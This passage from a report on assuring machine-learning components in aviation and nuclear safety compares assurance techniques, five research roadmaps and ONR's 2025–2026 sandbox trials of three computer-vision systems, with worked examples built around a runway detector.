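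| Built-in limits and rules | A limit or rule holds for every input | The limit or rule | Worked examples only; certified training still needs a verifier | That the answers are correct |
| Conformal prediction | A margin is wide enough at a chosen average rate | A score, a target and representative labelled cases | Runway boxes at a 70% target | Performance in each condition and after a distribution shift |
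| Protection levels | A bound on position error despite listed faults | The faults, their probabilities and reliable error estimates | One runway example | The effect of unlisted faults |
| Monitors for unfamiliar inputs | A warning, without a guarantee | Training data and a threshold for rejection | 2,212 artificial runway images | How many errors they catch in operation |
| Readable models | Reviewers can follow each decision | Meaningful inputs and expert judgement | Limits on four image measurements | That the rules are right |
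| Safety net | Correct advice at every grid point | A complete table of correct answers | 36.5 million grid points | Behaviour between grid points, and the table itself |

The third column lists most of what was missing at the start. Someone still has to decide which property matters, which faults are possible or what the right answers are. Conformal prediction and the monitors also need data that match operation, so they offer little protection in low sun if the team never photographed a runway in those conditions. The techniques do make the task smaller. A developer who can't specify the correct output for every image may still be able to specify a brightness limit, which a tool or the network's design can then apply to images nobody has tested.

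Developers who combine techniques have to check that one doesn't undermine another. A monitor that rejects some images changes the mix that remains, so a conformal margin calibrated on all images no longer has its stated coverage on the accepted ones. Developers have to run the calibration images through the same monitor first and calibrate only on those it accepts. Retraining the network invalidates its proofs and conformal margins, so developers must produce them again for each new version. A sensitivity limit or logical rule built into the design still holds after retraining.

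## What do the research roadmaps propose?

Five organisations have published roadmaps for closing the gaps that existing techniques leave. They list much the same problems but disagree about which to tackle first and how far anyone can ever assure a learned component.

### Who wrote the roadmaps

The oldest of the five is the *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) from SafeTRANS, a German research network for transport safety. Its contributors first wrote it in 2021 as a bid to the German research ministry for a national research centre. It sets out 47 challenges in eight groups, ranging from describing operational design domains (ODDs) to building safety cases. The academic contributors stood to gain funding, and those from Bosch, SAP, Siemens, Trumpf, Volkswagen and ZF methods for products their companies wanted to sell. Among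 the industry contributors was Braband, who co-wrote the proposal described earlier for giving AI a share of the failure budget.

In 2025, the National Academies, which advise the US government, published a research agenda with ten numbered gaps. They conclude that using machine learning safely requires a new engineering discipline. They don't sell or approve products, but an agenda like this can steer money towards its authors' own fields.

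Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the consultancy wrote under contract to ONR, the UK nuclear regulator, updates a 2021 plan. It divides four research areas into three overlapping phases, the last lasting up to ten years, and separately lists eleven priorities. Adelard could win some of the work it recommends. The *Route Map* also suggests that finer-grained claims, arguments and evidence, a framework Adelard promotes, could replace the two-part British nuclear case described earlier.

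The other two roadmaps come from regulators. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) sets out how the agency will develop guidance and rules. In the United States, an advisory committee asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2022 to start work on AI assurance (Pham, 2024, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). This led to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the agency signed in July 2024. Regulators have an interest in methods that fit their existing procedures, and the FAA's first principle is to use existing requirements unless they prove inadequate.

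| Roadmap | Source of specifications | Link between data and system quality | Borrowed from conventional engineering | AI techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTRANS | Rules extracted from observations, separately from training | A reference database for each ODD, with everything relevant labelled and in realistic proportions | Formal proof, hazard analysis, safety cases | Networks with built-in robustness, physical laws and logic |
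| National Academies | The training data, with written requirements for collecting them | Public datasets divided into scenarios, each with a stated harm | Risk analysis and tests of the whole system | New learning algorithms, causal models, uncertainty estimates, scalable verification |
| Adelard | Agreed principles, broken down into claims and evidence | Methods for assessing the data's properties and origin | Hazard analysis, layers of protection, guards and monitors | Simple, readable models that check complex ones |
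| EASA | Ordinary requirements down to the component, then the ODD and the data | Data management stands in for tracing requirements | Safety assessment, development assurance | Generalisation guarantees, explanations, formal methods |
| FAA | Three general properties instead of a trace to every detail | Little on data quality, but operating data can reveal faults | Existing aircraft rules and grades of rigour | Networks that stay fixed in service, stress tests, monitors |

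### Specifications inside or outside the data

The National Academies treat training data as the specification for a learned component. On this view, developers need requirements for the data and tools that show how a dataset varies, from the kinds of scene it contains to the raw signal.

SafeTRANS also calls for specifications that are independent of the training, presumably because a rule taken from the training images would repeat any errors in them. For example, software might derive from surveyed runways the rule that the near end always appears wider than the far end, and reject any answer that breaks it. SafeTRANS concedes that nobody yet knows how to extract such rules in general. For image classification, it isn't even clear what language could express the desired properties.

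A related problem is deciding what the labels should record. If a driving dataset labels adults and children alike as pedestrians, a car trained on it may predict that a child chasing a ball will look before crossing. SafeTRANS hopes that models of cause and effect could show which features matter for each function. But someone would have to suspect that age affects how people cross a road before including it in such a model.

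EASA keeps written requirements for as long as possible, then treats data management as a "proxy for requirements traceability". For the runway detector, developers could trace the requirement that it work at three nautical miles to the images taken at that distance. An assessor could then confirm that the images exist, but not that the network learned the right thing from them.

The FAA accepts that learned weights cannot be traced to requirements, and is exploring an alternative in which developers would have to show three "Overarching Properties". "Intent" means that the stated behaviour is the behaviour people want. "Correctness" means that the system does what the statement requires, and "innocuity" means that anything else it does is harmless. A runway detector that depends on fresh white paint could pass the first two if every test runway had fresh paint, but it would fail on innocuity.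 The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. The three properties give assessors better questions to ask than which requirement each weight traces to, but developers still need evidence to answer them.

### Low-risk uses or the hard cases first?

Adelard proposes introducing AI in stages. The first systems, such as software that predicts when a part needs maintenance, would have little effect on safety. Systems that conventional equipment can keep within safe limits would come next, followed by systems that are hard to monitor but whose failures do little damage. Safety-critical uses would come last, under tight restrictions.

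Adelard grades the risk by two questions: how much a failure would affect a safety function, and whether anyone would notice it.

| | No effect on safety | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure is easy to detect | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failure is hard to detect | Low | Medium | High |

The grid shows why a landing aid is a poor first project even if it only gives advice. The aid could display a plausible position that is 100 metres too high, which is harder to notice than a blank display. The grid leaves out how often failures happen because Adelard thinks this may be hard to determine for AI.

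The FAA also wants to start where risks are lower, with experimental aircraft and small drones. Developers and inspectors would learn how to write requirements, run tests and handle updates where mistakes do less harm. But this experience would be little evidence of failure rates in more critical uses. Even 30,000 failure-free drone landings would only support a claim of at most about one failure in 10,000 landings, and only for drones in the same conditions. The FAA lists how to move from low-criticality advice to safety-critical systems as a subject for research.

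According to SafeTRANS, some companies want to work on the hard cases now because most methods that work in a narrow ODD do not scale to a wide one. Line 1 of the Paris Metro, for example, runs without drivers because its builders closed the track to people and other trains, which makes the ODD narrow enough to specify. But closing off an environment is expensive, and a car maker can't close off a city.

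SafeTRANS doesn't expect more data to solve this. It cites a 2021 estimate that the computing needed for learning had grown with at least the ninth power of the improvement in performance. At that rate, halving the error rate would take at least 2⁹, or 512, times as much computing. The estimate describes past systems, and better algorithms could change it, but it is one reason SafeTRANS wants to build physical laws and logical rules into networks, so that the networks don't have to learn them from data. EASA reports a similar trend among applicants, some of whom have returned to rules and knowledge written by people because aviation's safety standards are so hard to meet with learning alone.

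The National Academies want to change what training aims for. Instead of minimising the average error for one mix of conditions, they propose dividing a task into scenarios, giving each a level of harm, and training the component to keep the risk acceptable for a whole range of mixes:

risk = Σ (share of scenario) × (failure rate in it) × (harm), for the worst mix in the range.

Suppose detector A misses 0.1% of runways in ordinary light and 30% in low sun, while detector B misses 1% and 5%. If every miss does the same harm, only the overall miss rates matter:

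| Share of approaches with low sun | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 6.1% | 1.8% |

Ordinary training on the first mix would favour A. A developer who wanted protection against both mixes would choose B and accept more misses on most days. The National Academies acknowledge this drawback and suggest combining several models, or switching between them, as conditions change.

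This suggestion could conflict with the regulators' plans. EASA considers learning during operation incompatible with current certification, and the FAA makes it a low priority because nobody can approve each new version in advance. Regulators should find it easier to accept switching between two fixed detectors, since developers can test both detectors and the rule that chooses between them. Developers would still need a reliable way to recognise low sun.

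### How much should safety depend on the learned part?

SafeTRANS treats guarantees for learned components as a set of research problems. Adelard expects that any useful AI system will sometimes be wrong and that the rest of the plant must tolerate its errors. Adelard also says AI may not be feasible for some safety-critical functions. EASA's position is between these two. One part of its framework covers evidence about the component, and another covers the risk that remains because developers can't always open the "black box".

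These positions overlap. SafeTRANS also calls for monitors and safe fallback states. The National Academies call for more scalable verification but do not think existing methods can scale to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the very large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

The FAA asks why, in designs where a trusted backup takes over from AI, the backup isn't the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance. For the drone that must stay inside a fixed area, the reason is that the backup can turn the drone round but can't carry out its mission. For the landing aid, nobody has a simple system that can find the runway in an image, so the only guaranteed fallback is to withhold guidance. If developers can't answer the FAA's question, either the AI is unnecessary or the backup is less capable than they assume.

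For now, Adelard's caution is easier to defend at the strictest failure rates, because no result described so far comes close to establishing such a rate for a learned vision component. The research is still useful, because a better detector triggers its guard less often and some tasks have no adequate guard.

### Which gaps have narrowed

Verification has advanced the most. In 2021, SafeTRANS said that automatic safety verification was in its infancy, even for simple feedforward networks. The 2026 competition results described earlier go well beyond that, but it is still difficult to verify networks under realistic changes in weather. It is also still difficult to prove that a network stays stable while it controls a machine whose movements affect its next input, which is another challenge SafeTRANS identified.

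The National Academies also list expressing uncertainty about complex outputs as a gap. Developers now have better ways to do this, such as margins around runway boxes and protection levels for aircraft position, but neither has been enough to certify a landing system. Work on the LARD datasets shows how to turn a landing into requirements on images, but not how much coverage is enough. LARD's scores also count detection errors without measuring the harm they would cause, so they aren't the kind of benchmark the National Academies want.

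Researchers have made less progress on handling changing conditions. The runway monitors described earlier rejected many good answers, and the learning bounds for deep networks remained inconclusive. No one has found a general way to extract an independent specification from observations or to rule out accidental correlations.

Progress in regulation is uneven. Adelard judges that the nuclear industry is still early in the first phase of its route map, five years after the original version, although it expects that phase to take only one or two years. It adds that the pace depends on how much the industry wants to use AI, so slow progress doesn't necessarily mean the research failed.

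EASA has completed more of its plan. Its draft third concept paper is the last one planned in the roadmap, and EASA says that it completes the planned technical scope by adding techniques such as symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. EASA also promises to amend the roadmap once a year on its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* web page, but in September 2026 it was still presenting the version from May 2023.

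The FAA planned to draft two policy documents by the end of 2024 and to issue its first position papers on particular uses in early 2026. Its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts in late September 2026, so the agency may have finished, delayed or dropped the two documents. The FAA also suggested in its roadmap that regulators might agree on methods for highly critical systems within three to five years (2027 to 2029). *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US government research report from June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently, though the research behind it ended in 2024.

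The two agencies' approaches also differ. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a 2025 conference paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, recommends ways to harmonise them or, failing that, to let them coexist. The three work for manufacturers (Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace), which would save money if one set of evidence satisfied both agencies.

The joint industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 could provide some common ground, but its first issue will be narrow. According to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the draft covers only supervised learning completed before the system enters service, and only up to assurance level C, which corresponds to "Major" failures. In the hazard table described earlier, a missed runway was Major but a wrong location was Hazardous. The standard would therefore cover only part of the runway detector's function, unless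 other equipment prevented the detector's errors from causing a wrong location.

### Three vision systems in the nuclear sandbox

Between September 2025 and March 2026, ONR tried out some of these ideas in a regulatory sandbox, where companies and regulators discuss a proposed system before anyone applies for approval. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), published in April, describes three uses of computer vision:

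| Task | Target or current performance | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Find defects in X-ray images of welds | Detect 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews those defects and a sample of the cleared images |
| Judge how runny radioactive sludge is from video of falling drops | Get at least two drops right in every set of three | An operator decides how far to fill the storage container |
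| Pick out particular items in mixed waste | About 80% detection now; the aim is to keep the manual process's record of no items sent to the wrong place | A conventional gamma detector checks the items the AI identifies |

The participants drafted parts of an assurance case for each use case. They found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is a weak endorsement, because it rests on workshops and limited information, and the sludge system had no training data yet. The project's stated aim was also to speed up deployment, and the companies involved expect large savings. Sellafield's published estimate for the sludge system alone is £100 million to £500 million. ONR stresses that the report is not a formal regulatory position and that a separate team would assess any real application.

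The weld target is modest enough to test. By the formula used earlier, detecting 29 independent defects without a miss would support it. But good manufacturing produces few defects, so even 29 may be hard to collect, and the developers would need 29 of each type if the target applied to each type separately. They may have to use artificial images or images from other applications.

Their datasets also contain no normal images. A test on such data can measure how many defects the system misses, but not how often it flags a sound weld. Flagging a fifth of all sound welds would not make the system fail the test, but it would give radiographers thousands of unnecessary images to review.

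Sampling the cleared images offers limited protection. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a defect that needs action and the system misses ten of them. A radiographer who checks a random 5% of the cleared images has only a 40% chance of seeing even one:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Other layers of protection against leaks are therefore very important. ONR also warns that people may lose skills as they rely more on AI. A radiographer who sees few of the images the system clears, for example, gets less practice at spotting what it missed.

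As with the runway detector, developers of the sludge system can obtain correct answers by measurement. They expect to drop materials of known consistency in a test rig, which avoids disagreements between annotators, but those materials may not behave like real sludge. The target also needs clarification, because ONR doesn't say what share of sets must pass. If the system judges 80% of drops correctly and its errors are independent, it gets at least two of three right in about 90% of sets. If it misjudges whole sets together, the figure is 80%.

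For the waste sorter, the gamma detector can catch an item that the AI wrongly picks out. But as ONR describes it, the detector checks only the items the AI has identified, so an assessor would want to know what catches the one in five items that the AI currently misses.

These cases support the plan to begin with systems whose effects other equipment and people can limit. ONR notes that machine learning did not play a significant role in some of the proposals, and that later steps would partly limit the damage from its errors. Restricting each model to a single task also made its results easier to check. But these limits did not remove the problem of specifying expected behaviour. ONR observes that when requirements are incomplete, a risk assessment has no clear basis for deciding what counts as a failure.

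ONR also thinks that not every change requires complete revalidation, and wants a method for deciding how much to repeat. Partial revalidation is reasonable if the same network runs on a new computer and produces the same outputs. It is harder to justify after retraining, when Adelard's earlier advice to repeat all the tests is safer.
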